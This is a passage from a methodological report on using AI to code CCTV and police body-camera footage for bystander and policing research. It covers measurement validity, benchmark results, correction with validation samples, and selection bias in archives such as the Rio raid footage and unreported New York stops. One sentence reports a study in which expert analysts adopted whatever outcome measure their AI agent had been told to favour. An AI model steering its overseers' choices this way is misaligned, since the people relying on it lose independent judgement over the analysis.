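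Even a falling individual rate would not prove that people become less willing to help. When three people are already holding a man back, a fourth has little to do. Liebst and colleagues call this helping saturation, and cite earlier camera research in which about three calming bystanders seemed to be enough. Latané and Nida had a similar concern about real groups in the laboratory. Offering help means something different once someone else has offered it, so they calculated the individual rate from the group's rate instead of counting helpers.

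Willingness, the chance that a bystander would help if nobody else had done so yet, is therefore a separate quantity to estimate. This is why Ng and Clifton model decisions. If three passengers decide to give up their seats and only the quickest has to stand, they count all three as having acted. A camera can't record a decision, but coders who note the time of each act can limit the analysis to the moments before anyone helps.

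### Does only the victim's question matter?

Someone under attack has no reason to care about the average bystander's chance of helping. Latané and Nida made this point themselves, and Philpot and colleagues call the chance that anyone helps the most pressing question for actual victims. On this view, half a century of research on individuals has addressed a question that doesn't matter to victims. That is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the bystander effect as proof that crowds are unsafe.

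But raising the situational rate means changing what individuals do, which is how training courses and public campaigns work. Darley and Latané hoped that people who understood why they hesitate might hesitate less. How much this would help a victim depends on the size of the crowd. If two bystanders act independently, raising each person's chance of helping from 30% to 40% lifts the situational rate from 51% to 64%. With sixteen, raising each person's chance from 23% to 33% lifts the rate only from 98.5% to 99.8%. Encouraging people to step in should therefore do the most good where few people are around, or where nobody present knows the victim. On a crowded street of bars, teaching people how to intervene well may be more useful. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* describes success in calming a fight as depending on the size of the group and on how well its members coordinate.

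Levine, Philpot and Kovalenko (2020), in *Rethinking the Bystander Effect in Violence Reduction Training Programs*, object that such training relies on the classic research even though the bystander effect "does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies". The Copenhagen result shows that this claim is too strong. A better reason for trainers to be careful is that telling people nobody helps in a crowd misstates the chance that anyone helps, whatever effect the crowd has on each person's chance of helping.

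### What the 100,000-clip claim would have to specify

The headline finding of the invented AI study from the start of this report was that larger crowds make people more willing to help. Suppose its clips show that each bystander helps 30% of the time when four are present and 15% of the time when twelve are. If bystanders act independently, the situational rate, which is the chance that at least one of them helps, rises from 76% to 86%. An AI system could correctly report that victims are more likely to get help in the larger crowd and that each person there is half as likely to give it, but neither result would support the claim that larger crowds make people more willing to help.

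Current AI systems can't be relied on to choose the right quantity unprompted. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 language models to write code for predicting risks in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In child welfare, for example, the goal was to predict what would happen to a child if social services did not step in, but the records included children social services had already helped, whose outcomes may have been better as a result. Footage has the same problem when it shows a bystander standing still after someone else has dealt with a fight.

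Without a hint in the instructions, the newer models wrote code for the right target in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of employment responses. When the researchers stated the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, the models succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses without a hint, the text acknowledged the problem but the code failed to fix it, so the calculation can be wrong even when the written explanation is sensible. Human supervision may not catch the error. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

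Models can get harder analyses wrong even with a clear specification. In *CausalVerify*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) gave language models causal questions with known reference answers. Of 426 analyses that ran without an error message, 15.5% either missed the reference estimate by more than half its value or produced no usable estimate. In a related test, giving the models the correct design and its technical conventions raised their success rate from 15.0% to 51.5%.

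Before anyone could test the claim about crowds, its authors would have to state:

- whether the rate belongs to each bystander or to the whole incident
- which acts count as help, and how soon they must happen
- whether a bystander still counts after someone else has stepped in
- which crowd sizes they are comparing, since few people on a busy street are ever the only bystander
- which places and kinds of incident the claim covers
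- whether it describes the clips or predicts what would change if more people were present

A testable version might be that, in city-centre quarrels where nobody has yet stepped in, a given bystander is more likely to try to calm things down within the next minute if twelve people are present than if only four were present at the same quarrel.

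## Whether the system measures the behaviour it names

To estimate a quantity such as the chance that a bystander tries to calm a quarrel within a minute, the software has to find those attempts in the footage. Suppose a man walks up to two people who are arguing and raises his palms. The software may miss the gesture, which is a detection error. Or it may detect the gesture but label it as help when the man was inviting one of them to fight. The second error is a problem of measurement validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it names. Better detection would not fix it, because the gesture was a poor sign of help.

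Human coders face the same problem. Those in the three-city camera study counted calming gestures as intervention and agreed closely with one another, but their agreement doesn't establish that a raised palm meant what the rules assumed. The problem gets worse the further a label goes beyond what is visible. "He put an arm across the other man's chest" describes a visible action, "he helped" interprets it, and "he was willing to help" is a claim about a motive. Someone who drags a friend out of a fight, for example, may only want to keep the friend out of jail.

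The Rochester body-camera project shows how much can depend on the concept being measured. One annotator judged 278 of 500 windows worth reviewing, and the other only 59. Keita and colleagues report that the two annotators agreed on 55% of the windows, with a Cohen's kappa (scaled like Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.171. Yet 56 of the 59 windows were also among the 278, so the annotators mostly differed in how much it took to make a window worth reviewing. They disagreed on about 10% of windows where the stated reason was that nothing notable had happened, and on 63% where it was an interaction between an officer and a member of the public.

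The software agreed with the first annotator better than the second annotator did (a kappa of 0.290). This shows only that the software's threshold was closer to hers, not that it performed at a human level. "Help" is probably less ambiguous than "worth reviewing", though more ambiguous than "drew a gun".

### Detecting acts in police video

The EgoPolice benchmark, which Gonzalez Saez-Diez and colleagues released in July 2026, concentrates on acts that leave fairly little to interpretation. It contains 185 hours of public body-camera footage from police departments in Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia. According to Princeton Engineering, 33 students annotated clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute, noting whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical aid. The models had to classify the actions and answer multiple-choice questions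 about the footage.

The twelve models included GPT 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen 2.5VL and Llama-VID. On one-minute clips, the best score was 77% and the worst was 11%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the paper counts among the best video models, was one of those that struggled to recognise a drawn weapon. Princeton Engineering's statement that models can't identify basic details "in 1 out of 4 cases" matches the error rate of the best models, so it understates how often the others fail.

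Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a system detects rare acts. Suppose officers draw a weapon in 1% of 10,000 clips, and a much better system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%. It flags 95 of the 100 clips with a drawn weapon, but also 495 of the 9,900 without one. About five in six flags are wrong, and a researcher who counted the flags would report drawn weapons in 5.9% of clips. A system that never reported a weapon would be 99% accurate but would miss all 100 clips with one.

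The Princeton team did not test the specialised products that police departments already use, and newer general models have come out since. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested three general models released in 2026 and their own hybrid system. They used 27 publicly released recordings from 16 British police forces, totalling 118 minutes, and a list of 16 event types such as handcuffing, Taser use and stop and search.

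The main score, F1, combines the share of reported events that are correct with the share of real events that the system finds. A perfect score is 100. A reported event counts as correct only if it has the right label and overlaps enough in time with an event in the answer key. An event is unsupported if the picture and sound do not adequately back it up.

| System | Event F1 | Unsupported events | Speech given to the wrong role | F1 with mostly shouting or crowd noise |
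|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid system | 63.1 | 13.6% | 27.7% | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 14.2% | 30.8% | 44.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 21.7% | 36.2% | 38.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 29.5% | 47.6% | 37.8 |

All of these errors would matter in a study of bystanders. "Leave him alone" is an attempt to help if a bystander says it, and part of the quarrel if one of the original parties does. An analysis of who acted first also needs to put events in the right order. Even when the hybrid system found the right event, its interval and the reference interval shared on average only 44% of the time they jointly covered. Much street-camera footage has no sound, and without its audio component the hybrid's F1 fell to 56.5.

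The test is small, though. Only three recordings consisted mostly of shouting or crowd noise, and Mustafa and Husain give no confidence intervals. Most of the footage came through news outlets, which favour dramatic incidents. Two other AI models drafted the answer key before people corrected it, so events that both models overlooked may be missing from it. Another model judged which events were unsupported. When people checked 100 of its judgements, it had accepted one of the 25 events they rejected. With so few cases, the true rate of this error could be as high as one in five.

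The two police tests used different footage and scoring, so comparing them can't show how fast models are improving. They also don't include the newest systems. They give good reason to test whichever system a study uses on that study's own footage, but they can't reliably predict how that system will perform.

### The Virginia Beach test

Some software scores a person's overall manner rather than individual acts. *Police de-escalation training and its effects on communication* (McLean, Bussey and colleagues, 2026) offers an unusual chance to test such scores. It reports a randomised trial in Virginia Beach in which some officers took a de-escalation course immediately and others waited a year. People then coded body-camera clips from before and after the training. Trained officers were more likely to try to start a personal conversation and less likely to keep repeating commands. They also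 showed more empathy, but that difference was only marginally significant.

*Artificial intelligence in police research* ran the same footage through TrustStat, a commercial program that rates officers on respect, calm, tone, clarity and rapport. The program had no data on who had taken the course. The researchers first checked whether its scores were related to what the human coders had recorded.

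| Human code | Correlation with respect | With calm | With tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to start a personal conversation | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Repeated commands | −0.38 | −0.35 | −0.37 |
| Showed empathy | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The correlations run in the expected directions, but they are weak. The respect score shares about 14% of its variation with repeated commands and 5% with empathy (these figures are the squared correlations). Several other human codes had no apparent relation to any TrustStat score. The clarity score was higher when officers issued more commands and lower when coders saw empathy, so it may measure something closer to authority.

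TrustStat rated trained officers significantly higher on respect, calm and tone. On the three outcomes from the original trial (conversation, repeated commands and empathy), the comparison lists no significant difference for the software. This is not very surprising, because none of TrustStat's five scores measures those acts directly.

The paper's abstract nevertheless states that the AI analysis "reaches the same conclusion as the original study". This is fair if the conclusion is that training improved how officers communicated. The order of training was random and the software had no information about it, so the higher scores probably reflect something the course changed. But no specific outcome improved under both methods. The three successful scores also have nearly identical correlations with repeated commands, which suggests that they overlap and shouldn't count as three separate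 confirmations.

It is also hard to tell what the scores measure, because Polis Solutions, the company behind TrustStat, declined to explain how the program produces them, citing trade secrets. The company also makes the training, and it may well have built the same idea of good communication into both products, even if it didn't tune one to favour the other. Officers who picked up the course's phrases could then score higher without treating anyone better, even if the software didn't know which group they were in. A trial of another company's course would be a better test, as would ratings from the people the officers stopped.

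The scores also cannot replace a measure of force, which many departments want de-escalation training to reduce. McLean and colleagues found that the training did not reduce use of force. Nix, in *Does De-Escalation Training Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?*, suggests that force is rare and depends on much besides communication. A department that judged the course by TrustStat alone would have seen an improvement and might have assumed that force had fallen too. The researchers recommend such tools only as a first pass to find patterns that deserve a closer look, and the evidence supports only that use.

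### Errors that grow with the crowd

In the invented 100,000-clip study, a low error rate could still produce a false finding about crowds. Suppose the software wrongly codes 2% of inactive bystanders as helping, and makes these errors independently. In an incident where nobody helps, the chance that it reports at least one helper among *n* bystanders is

1 − 0.98^*n*

Even if the software has a specificity of 98% for each person, it is more likely to be wrong about an incident when more bystanders are present. If no bystander shows the behaviour and the software's errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly detects the behaviour in at least one of them is about 4% with two bystanders and 28% with sixteen.

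The error distorts the individual helping rate much less, adding at most two percentage points in a crowd of any size. The same software could therefore be adequate for studying individuals but misleading about whether anyone helped. The 28% figure assumes that the errors are independent. If darkness made the software misread everyone in a clip at once, and it made no other errors, it would report a false helper in 2% of unhelped incidents, whatever the size of the crowd. Real footage probably falls between these two cases.

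Crowds can also hide help, because bodies block the camera's view of a hand on a shoulder. Suppose exactly one person helps in 60% of incidents, whether two or sixteen bystanders are present, and nobody helps in the rest. If the software misses 5% of helpers when there are two bystanders and 30% when there are sixteen, it will detect help in 57% of the incidents with two bystanders and 42% of those with sixteen. Large crowds will then look worse for victims, even though help is equally common at both sizes.

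| Errors the software makes | 2 bystanders | 16 bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Wrongly codes 2% of inactive bystanders as helping | 62% | 71% |
| Misses 5% of helpers in the small crowd, 30% in the large one | 57% | 42% |
| Both | 59% | 58% |

In the last row, the errors almost cancel, so the totals look excellent even though the software reports a helper in 28% of the large incidents where nobody helped and reports no help in 22% of those where somebody did. Checking that the software's overall rate matches the rate from human coders would therefore not reveal these errors. The errors would also no longer cancel in film with better light or a different camera angle.

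Software can miscount bystanders in a similar way. Helpers tend to move into the open, near the quarrel, while people at the back are hidden behind others. If three of sixteen bystanders help and the software detects all three but counts only ten bystanders, the measured rate of helping per person is 30% instead of 19%. In large crowds, this error could conceal a real bystander effect.

An annotator can have high overall accuracy and still distort a comparison between groups. In a simulation by Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, the least accurate of three annotators came closest to a drug's true effect. They generated 10,000 patient records in which the drug raised the odds of a side effect by a factor of 2.7, and simulated three annotators labelling them. The first was right 85% of the time and made its errors at random, which reduced the odds ratio to about 1.9. The second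 was right 93.6% of the time but missed a quarter of the side effects among treated patients and only 1% among the rest, which reduced the odds ratio to about 1.4. The third was right 93.8% of the time but mostly missed side effects in the untreated group, which raised the odds ratio to about 4.2.

### How the model and the prompt change the conclusion

Two AI models with similar accuracy can make different mistakes, so the choice of model can change a result. Yang and Wang showed this with a randomised trial of a literacy programme for 5,494 American schoolchildren. When human raters scored the children's essays, the estimated effect on social studies writing was 0.44. When eight language models rescored the essays with the same rubric, the estimates all showed a benefit but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Randomisation made the two groups of children comparable, but it could not correct the scoring.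 The estimate closest to 0.44 came from a model whose scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human scores, not from the model with the highest correlation (0.73).

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on a much larger scale. They repeated 37 text-coding tasks from published social science with 18 language models and several prompts for each task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each one, they checked whether the model's labels led to the same conclusion as the human labels.

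Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, averaged with equal weight for hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human data. The smallest models did so about half the time. The models' labels more often missed a real difference than showed a false one, but GPT-4o, one of the best models tested, still produced a significant result in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none.

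Someone who chose the model and prompt to get a particular answer could introduce far worse errors. In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this only to 69.7%. In 68.3% of the cases with a real difference, some combination produced a statistically significant difference in the opposite direction. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that honest researchers can also be misled. Models err in different directions, so changing model halfway through a project may reverse the conclusion even if the analysis stays the same.

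These results come from text and from models that are now old. Some of the disagreement is unsurprising, since changing a few labels can make a result that just missed significance significant, and false positives were most common among such borderline results. But errors also persisted for strong effects. Baumann and colleagues found no significant relation between how well human coders agreed on a task and how often the models led to wrong conclusions about it. The high agreement among the people who coded the bystander footage is therefore no assurance that software could replace them.

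### Correcting the errors with a validation sample

Researchers can correct for such errors without knowing why the software makes them. They need a validation sample, a random subset of clips that careful human coders also code. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method. For an average, such as the share of clips in which somebody helped, it works like this:

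1. Run the software on all the clips.
2. Draw some of the clips at random and have people code them without seeing the software's labels.
3. In those clips, calculate how far the software's average is above or below the human one.
4. Subtract that difference from the software's average in the remaining clips.

Let *f* be the software's label and *Y* the human one, with 1 for help and 0 for no help. With *n* clips in the validation sample and *N* others, the corrected estimate is

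(1/*N*) Σ *f* − (1/*n*) Σ (*f* − *Y*)

where the first sum runs over the *N* clips that only the software has coded and the other over the *n* that people have coded too. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(*V*₁/*n* + *V*₂/*N*)

where *V*₁ is the variance of the software's errors, *f* − *Y*, and *V*₂ is the variance of its labels.

Suppose people code 1,000 of the 100,000 clips, and the software reports help in 70% of the other 99,000. Among the 1,000, it reports help in 100 clips where the coders found none and misses it in 30 where they found it. Its rate is therefore 7 percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate is 63%, with a margin of about 2.2 points either way. Without the correction, the study would have reported 70% with a margin of 0.3 points, which doesn't account for the software's errors.

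The human codes alone would have given 64%, with a margin of 3.0 points. Adding the software's labels narrows the interval about as much as coding another 800 clips by hand would, but only if the software is fairly accurate. If it were wrong in 30% of the clips, with as many false reports as misses, the margin would be about 3.4 points, and the researchers would do better to ignore its labels. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by estimating from the data how much weight to give the software's labels. If the weight is zero, the method uses the human codes alone.

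Correcting the overall average would not fix the comparison between crowds. In the earlier example where the software's only errors were false detections of helpers, it overstated the rate by about 2 points with two bystanders and 11 with sixteen. If the incidents were evenly divided between the two crowd sizes, subtracting the average error of roughly 6 points from both rates would leave the false gap unchanged. The researchers would have to estimate the error for each crowd size or use a method that builds the correction into the regression.

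Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, provide one, which they call design-based supervised learning. It replaces every label with a corrected one:

*g* + (*R*/*π*) × (*Y* − *g*)

Here *g* is a prediction of the human code, based on the software's label and other facts about the clip. *R* is 1 if people coded the clip and 0 if they did not, and *π* is the clip's chance of entering the validation sample. A clip that nobody coded keeps its prediction. If people coded one clip in a hundred, each coded clip stands for a hundred, so the formula multiplies its prediction error by 100.

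The corrected value for a single clip can look absurd. If the prediction was 0.9 and the coder found no help, it is −89.1. But the corrected values are right on average across many clips, and the researchers can use them in an ordinary regression on crowd size. To avoid overfitting, they train the prediction model on a different part of the validation sample from the clips it helps correct.

The method works even if the software is badly biased, as long as the researchers know each clip's chance of being selected and every clip had some chance. They can sample more of the crowded scenes, where the errors are likely to be worst. Uncorrected errors can make confidence intervals unreliable even when the labels are good. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues with labels that were 90% accurate, uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

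Baumann and colleagues found that correction brought false positives down to, or close to, the intended level, but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than simply mixing human and machine labels. On average, 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used the models. A team that can code 1,000 clips by hand should at least report the results from those clips alone. Better software would strengthen the case for using machine labels, as the example of the 100,000 clips suggests.

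A published accuracy score cannot replace a validation sample, because a system's errors on American police video may differ from its errors on Dutch street film. The method also corrects the software towards the human coders, so the result depends on who they are. In Rochester, the software placed about 33% of all windows above "Boring". Using the formula for an average, one annotator's judgements would raise that figure to about 55% and the other's would lower it to about 11%.

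The coders therefore need a clear definition of help and, where possible, better evidence than the software had, such as sound, a second camera angle or the police file. Even then, a validation sample drawn from saved clips can only correct errors in how those clips were coded, because it contains none of the quarrels that the cameras missed or the operators deleted.

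## Which incidents get recorded

Even a study that codes every clip correctly can describe only the incidents that somebody recorded and kept. Losing a tenth of the clips at random to a failing hard disk shrinks the sample without biasing the results. But if operators delete the clips in which a bystander quickly ended the quarrel, selection bias will make people look less helpful than they are.

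### How 1,225 clips became 219

Philpot and colleagues found that someone stepped in at nine in ten street conflicts, but their study included only conflicts that met several criteria. The cameras covered only entertainment and business districts, so the study could not include a quarrel in a suburb or a Cape Town township. Some of the bystanders had probably been drinking, which may have changed how they judged the risk of stepping in.

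Next, a camera operator had to notice the quarrel. Operators in all three cities had the same instructions to record every conflict, from an animated disagreement to serious violence. They usually began when they saw signs of possible violence, such as an angry posture or gesture, and stopped when the conflict died down or the police separated the parties. If a friend calmed someone down within seconds, the operator may never have started recording. The clips that do exist could also be missing help that came before the operator noticed anything.

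The researchers then cut 1,225 clips to 219. Many of these exclusions probably did no harm, because the rules removed duplicates and clips of traffic accidents, robberies, begging and drug deals, which the claim was not about. Two other rules could matter more. One excluded conflicts where police or paramedics were already present at the start, and the other excluded clips that were too dark, blurred or interrupted to code. Police tend to patrol busy streets, and people in a dense crowd block the camera's view, so both rules may have removed large crowds more often than small ones.

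After applying the rules, the researchers calculated that about 210 clips would be enough to detect a fairly small association (an odds ratio of around 1.75), so they saw no need to readmit poorer clips. That was reasonable, but the calculation deals only with chance error, and a large enough sample can still be unrepresentative.

Police files are more selective, because they can leave out quarrels that bystanders calmed. They could also over-represent incidents with helpful bystanders, since a helpful bystander may be the person who calls the police. The Copenhagen footage has the same problem, because it came from assaults known to the police.

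### When a filter distorts the comparison

A filter can distort how often people help, how helping varies with crowd size, or both. For the relation with crowd size, four numbers matter. Let *s*₁₁ be the chance that the data include an incident with a large crowd where somebody helped, and *s*₁₀ the chance for a large crowd where nobody did. For small crowds, the corresponding chances are *s*₀₁ and *s*₀₀. Then

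observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (*s*₁₁ × *s*₀₀) / (*s*₁₀ × *s*₀₁)

The formula holds because recording multiplies the odds of help by *s*₁₁/*s*₁₀ in large crowds and by *s*₀₁/*s*₀₀ in small crowds, and the odds ratio divides one of these odds by the other.

Suppose somebody helps in 80% of incidents regardless of crowd size, so the true odds ratio is 1. Suppose also that operators record 60% of large-crowd incidents in which someone helps, perhaps because a person pushing through a crowd is easy to notice, and 30% of all other incidents.

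| Type of incident | Number that happen | Chance of recording | Number recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large crowd, somebody helps | 80 | 60% | 48 |
| Large crowd, nobody helps | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| Small crowd, somebody helps | 80 | 30% | 24 |
| Small crowd, nobody helps | 20 | 30% | 6 |

In the recorded footage, someone helps in 48 of 54 incidents with large crowds (89%) and in 24 of 30 with small ones (80%). The odds of someone helping are 8 and 4, an odds ratio of 2. An AI system could code every clip correctly and still report that victims are safer in large crowds, even though the only difference was in which incidents the operators noticed.

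Now suppose that operators record 60% of incidents where somebody helps and 30% of all others, regardless of crowd size. If the true helping rate is 80% for both large and small crowds, the recorded rate will be 89% for both. The odds ratio is still 1, because the filter doubles the odds of help in both groups and the doubling cancels out. The same thing happens when there is a real difference. If somebody helps in 80% of incidents with large crowds and 60% of those with small ones, the recorded rates are 89% and 75%, and the odds ratio remains about 2.7. The filter preserves only the odds ratio, since the gap in percentage points shrinks from 20 to 14.

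Excluding incidents based only on crowd size also does not change the odds ratio. The two exclusion rules in the three-city study are therefore less worrying, because they could create a false relation only if they removed helped and unhelped incidents at different rates, and if that difference varied between large and small crowds. Medical researchers rely on the same property of the odds ratio when they compare patients with a disease to a sample of people without it.

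The three-city result would survive a moderate filter, but only narrowly. Its odds ratio for crowds that differed by about 26 people was 12.72, with an interval from 1.96 to 82.50. A filter as strong as the one in the table would roughly halve the odds ratio to 6.4, with an interval from 0.98 to 41, which just includes 1, the value for no association. A filter would have to be more than six times as strong to explain away the central estimate.

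Clips shared online could produce the opposite error. Somebody has to film the incident and post it, and other people have to find it interesting enough to share. A crowd that watches a beating without helping probably attracts more interest than two strangers who stop a shoving match. Suppose again that somebody helps in 80% of incidents, whatever the size of the crowd, but that people share 1% of those in which a large crowd does nothing and 0.1% of the rest. Somebody would then help in only 29% of the shared clips with large crowds, against 80% of those with small ones. A system trained to find patterns in these clips would report a large bystander effect that did not exist across all the incidents.

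### The Rio police raid

The most consequential events can be missing from a large archive. On 28 October 2025, about 2,500 police officers set out to raid two low-income districts of Rio de Janeiro, according to Human Rights Watch's *A Strategy of Death* (2026). The operation led to the deaths of five officers and 117 other people. Brazil's Supreme Court had required police to wear body cameras on such raids, but Human Rights Watch's *Machine-Enabled Forensics* (2026) reports that only 23% of the officers did. Many of the cameras had low batteries before the raid began.

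The organisation obtained 4,400 hours of footage (nearly 4,000 according to its accompanying video). One person would have needed about six months to watch it all without a break. Software and AI models synchronised the recordings, mapped the officers' positions and searched for gunshots and signs of tampering, and experts reviewed the results. None of the footage the experts reviewed showed a killing.

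If each of the 117 deaths had independently had a 23% chance of appearing on film, the footage would have shown about 27 of them. The deaths were not independent, and officers with cameras may have been elsewhere, so their absence from the footage doesn't by itself prove that anyone interfered. Two recordings provide more direct evidence. In one, an officer covers the lens as colleagues pass, and he or another officer warns that the team has a camera. Prosecutors later charged the officer who covered the lens with tampering. In the other, an officer works at the lock of somebody's front door, takes off his camera once the door is open and leaves it unattended for more than an hour.

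The software did not flag that second recording at first because the camera was still capturing an image, so the researchers trained another model. Human Rights Watch concludes that officers consistently obstructed cameras at decisive moments, namely during arrests and shootouts and when entering homes. The best test of that claim is to compare how often cameras were obstructed at those moments and when little was happening.

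An AI system given only the body-camera footage would have counted no killings in the deadliest one-day police operation documented in Brazil, and no statistical correction could have fixed the count. Researchers who know that footage captures 30% of some kind of event can count each recorded case as a little more than three, but this footage captured none of the killings, so there was nothing to multiply. The investigators knew how many people had died because they also had autopsy reports, and they drew on 41 interviews and nearly 600 other photographs and videos.

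### Unreported stops in New York

Footage can also expose gaps in other records. Police in New York must file a report on every stop, legally defined as an encounter that the person is not free to leave. An audit in 2024 found no report for about 41% of the stops it confirmed, though the figure had fallen to 27% by the second quarter of 2025. Officers recorded about 4.7 million videos of investigative encounters in 2023, too many for reviewers to search by hand for other unreported stops.

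*Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (Denerstein, 2026) presents research by Rob Voigt and three colleagues that tested whether software could find unreported stops from the words people spoke. Denerstein, the police department's court-appointed monitor, filed it in April 2026. The researchers transcribed the recordings automatically and trained models on encounters that legal experts had already classified. They balanced each test so that guessing would be right half the time.

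| What the model had to do | Source of the encounters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tell properly documented stops from low-level encounters | 1,702 from spring 2022, assessed by retired judges, minus the misdocumented ones | 91.0% |
| Find unreported stops among encounters that officers had labelled low-level | 1,156 from 2022 to 2024, assessed by the monitor's team | 72.9% |
| Tell any stop from a low-level encounter | Both samples | 81.7% |

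The researchers studied how officers ask for consent to a search using a further sample of 1,770 encounters in which officers had documented asking. Accuracy was highest on the easiest task, but the relevant figure for finding stops missing from the records is 72.9%. The University of Michigan credits "language models" with the results, but these accuracies came from a simpler method that learns which words and short phrases go with a stop, and fine-tuned language models were no more accurate.

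The researchers then simulated an audit. Of the 1,156 recordings that officers had labelled low-level, the monitor's team had judged 216 (18.7%) to be unreported stops. Unreported stops made up 36.3% of the 300 recordings that the model ranked highest, so reviewers who watched only those would have found half of the total. A random 300 would have contained about 56. The half that the model ranked lower would have taken much longer to find. Some of these were probably stops because of things a transcript leaves out, such as officers standing around a person so that he could not walk away.

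One extrapolation in the study looks wrong. The model's top-ranked choices were all correct, and the researchers describe this group as the top 3% of recordings. They calculate that the top 3% of the 183,000 low-level recordings made each month, or 5,490, would very likely be unreported stops. But the group contained seven stops, which is 3% of the 216 unreported stops and only 0.6% of the 1,156 recordings. At that rate, the monthly figure would be about 1,100. The retired judges also found that only about 3% of low-level encounters involved a stop at all, so 5,490 would be nearly every unreported stop in the city. The researchers call their estimate rough, and seven correct choices out of seven are compatible with a true success rate as low as 59%.

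The 3% and the 18.7% differ partly because the judges' sample included simple requests for information, while the monitor's team looked only at encounters that officers had labelled one level higher, where officers may ask accusatory questions. A success rate from one set of recordings therefore does not carry over to another. Recordings picked out by a model also can't be used to estimate how common unreported stops are. Treating the model's top 300 as a representative sample would put the share at 36.3%, almost twice the real one, so the study recommends that the monitor keep drawing random samples alongside any targeted search.

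The missing stops also differ from the reported ones. The monitor earlier found that as few as 17% of the stops that officers had mislabelled as low-level in 2023 were lawful. In a sample of reviewed stops from the third quarter of 2024, 89% were lawful. The years differ, but the gap is so large that official records almost certainly overstate how often stops are lawful. Body-camera footage can also omit the opening moments of a stop if the officer switches the camera on late, and those moments may be when the person learned whether he could leave.

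### People whom the police saw and did not stop

Even complete footage of stops would leave out people whom officers noticed but did not stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) show in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that this omission can bias comparisons of how officers treat people of different races after a stop. The bias arises if officers discriminate when they decide whom to investigate, and it remains even if the question is only about people they stopped.

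In an invented example, police see 1,000 white and 1,000 Black civilians who behave in the same ways. They stop 100 people in each group for serious reasons, and another 200 Black people for trivial reasons they would have ignored in a white person.

| | White civilians | Black civilians |
|---|---|---|
| People the police see | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops for serious reasons | 100 | 100 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 30 | 36 |
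| Stops for trivial reasons | 0 | 200 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 0 | 6 |
| Force per stop | 30% | 14% |
| Force per person seen | 3.0% | 4.2% |

Black civilians face more force in serious stops and more force overall, yet in the records, police appear to use force on them half as often. The trivial stops, which are themselves discriminatory, seldom end in force, so they lower the average rate of force per stop.

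Knox and colleagues correct for this with an estimate of ρ, the share of minority stops that would not have happened if the civilian had been white. In the example, ρ is two-thirds. If the 300 stopped Black civilians had been white, police would have let two-thirds of them pass and used force on 30% of the rest, which is 10% of the total. They actually used force on 14%. The effect of race among those stopped is therefore

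14% − (1 − ρ) × 30% = 4 percentage points

whereas the uncorrected comparison gives minus 16 points. The records themselves can't supply ρ. The article gives values of 0.32 for comparisons involving Black civilians and 0.35 for Hispanic ones, taken from a separate analysis, and Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, in *Corrigendum*, later revisited the estimates that depend on them.

The method also relies on several assumptions, including that the records contain every stop and that officers never stop a white person they would have let pass if that person were Black. The New York audits contradict the first assumption.

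Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, accept the warning about police records but object to the quantity that Knox and colleagues chose to estimate. They prove that the effect of race among people already stopped can point in the opposite direction from discrimination in the stops and in the use of force, even when those two agree. They prefer to compare the risk of force in all encounters, including those in which police see someone and do nothing:

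true risk ratio = risk ratio in the records × (odds that a stopped person is from a minority) / (odds that a person the police see is)

In the example, the ratio calculated from the records is 14% divided by 30%, or 0.47. Black civilians outnumber white civilians three to one among the stops but are equal in number among the people seen, so the recorded ratio must be multiplied by 3, which gives a true ratio of 1.4. This approach doesn't require ρ and makes fewer assumptions, but it still requires complete records of stops.

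The difficulty is now in estimating the last term, because nobody counts the people police see. Zhao and colleagues reanalysed New York's data and had to use two substitutes for this count, a population survey of the wider metropolitan area and a national survey about contact with the police. They conclude that the usual comparison may understate the effect of race by a factor of ten or more. That figure depends on how accurate the substitutes are. If police spend more time in minority neighbourhoods, minorities make up a larger share of the people police see than of the population, and the correction is too large.

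In a newer reply, Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026) point out that even with a corrected disparity, inferring discrimination in the use of force requires a second assumption, that the chance that an encounter involves a minority civilian does not vary between encounters in the same patrol context. If, on the same beat and shift, officers meet minority civilians more often after reports of a weapon and white civilians more often during quiet patrols, force could differ by race even if officers would have treated anyone in the same encounter alike. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) proposes other target quantities that are robust to some hidden differences of this kind, and stresses the value of data on where people travel.

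None of these replies justifies the simple comparison of stops. They differ on which quantity should replace it and what outside information that would require. The 2020 argument is strongest in showing that police records can have a reassuring pattern even when there is discrimination, but it is weaker as a way to measure how much there is.

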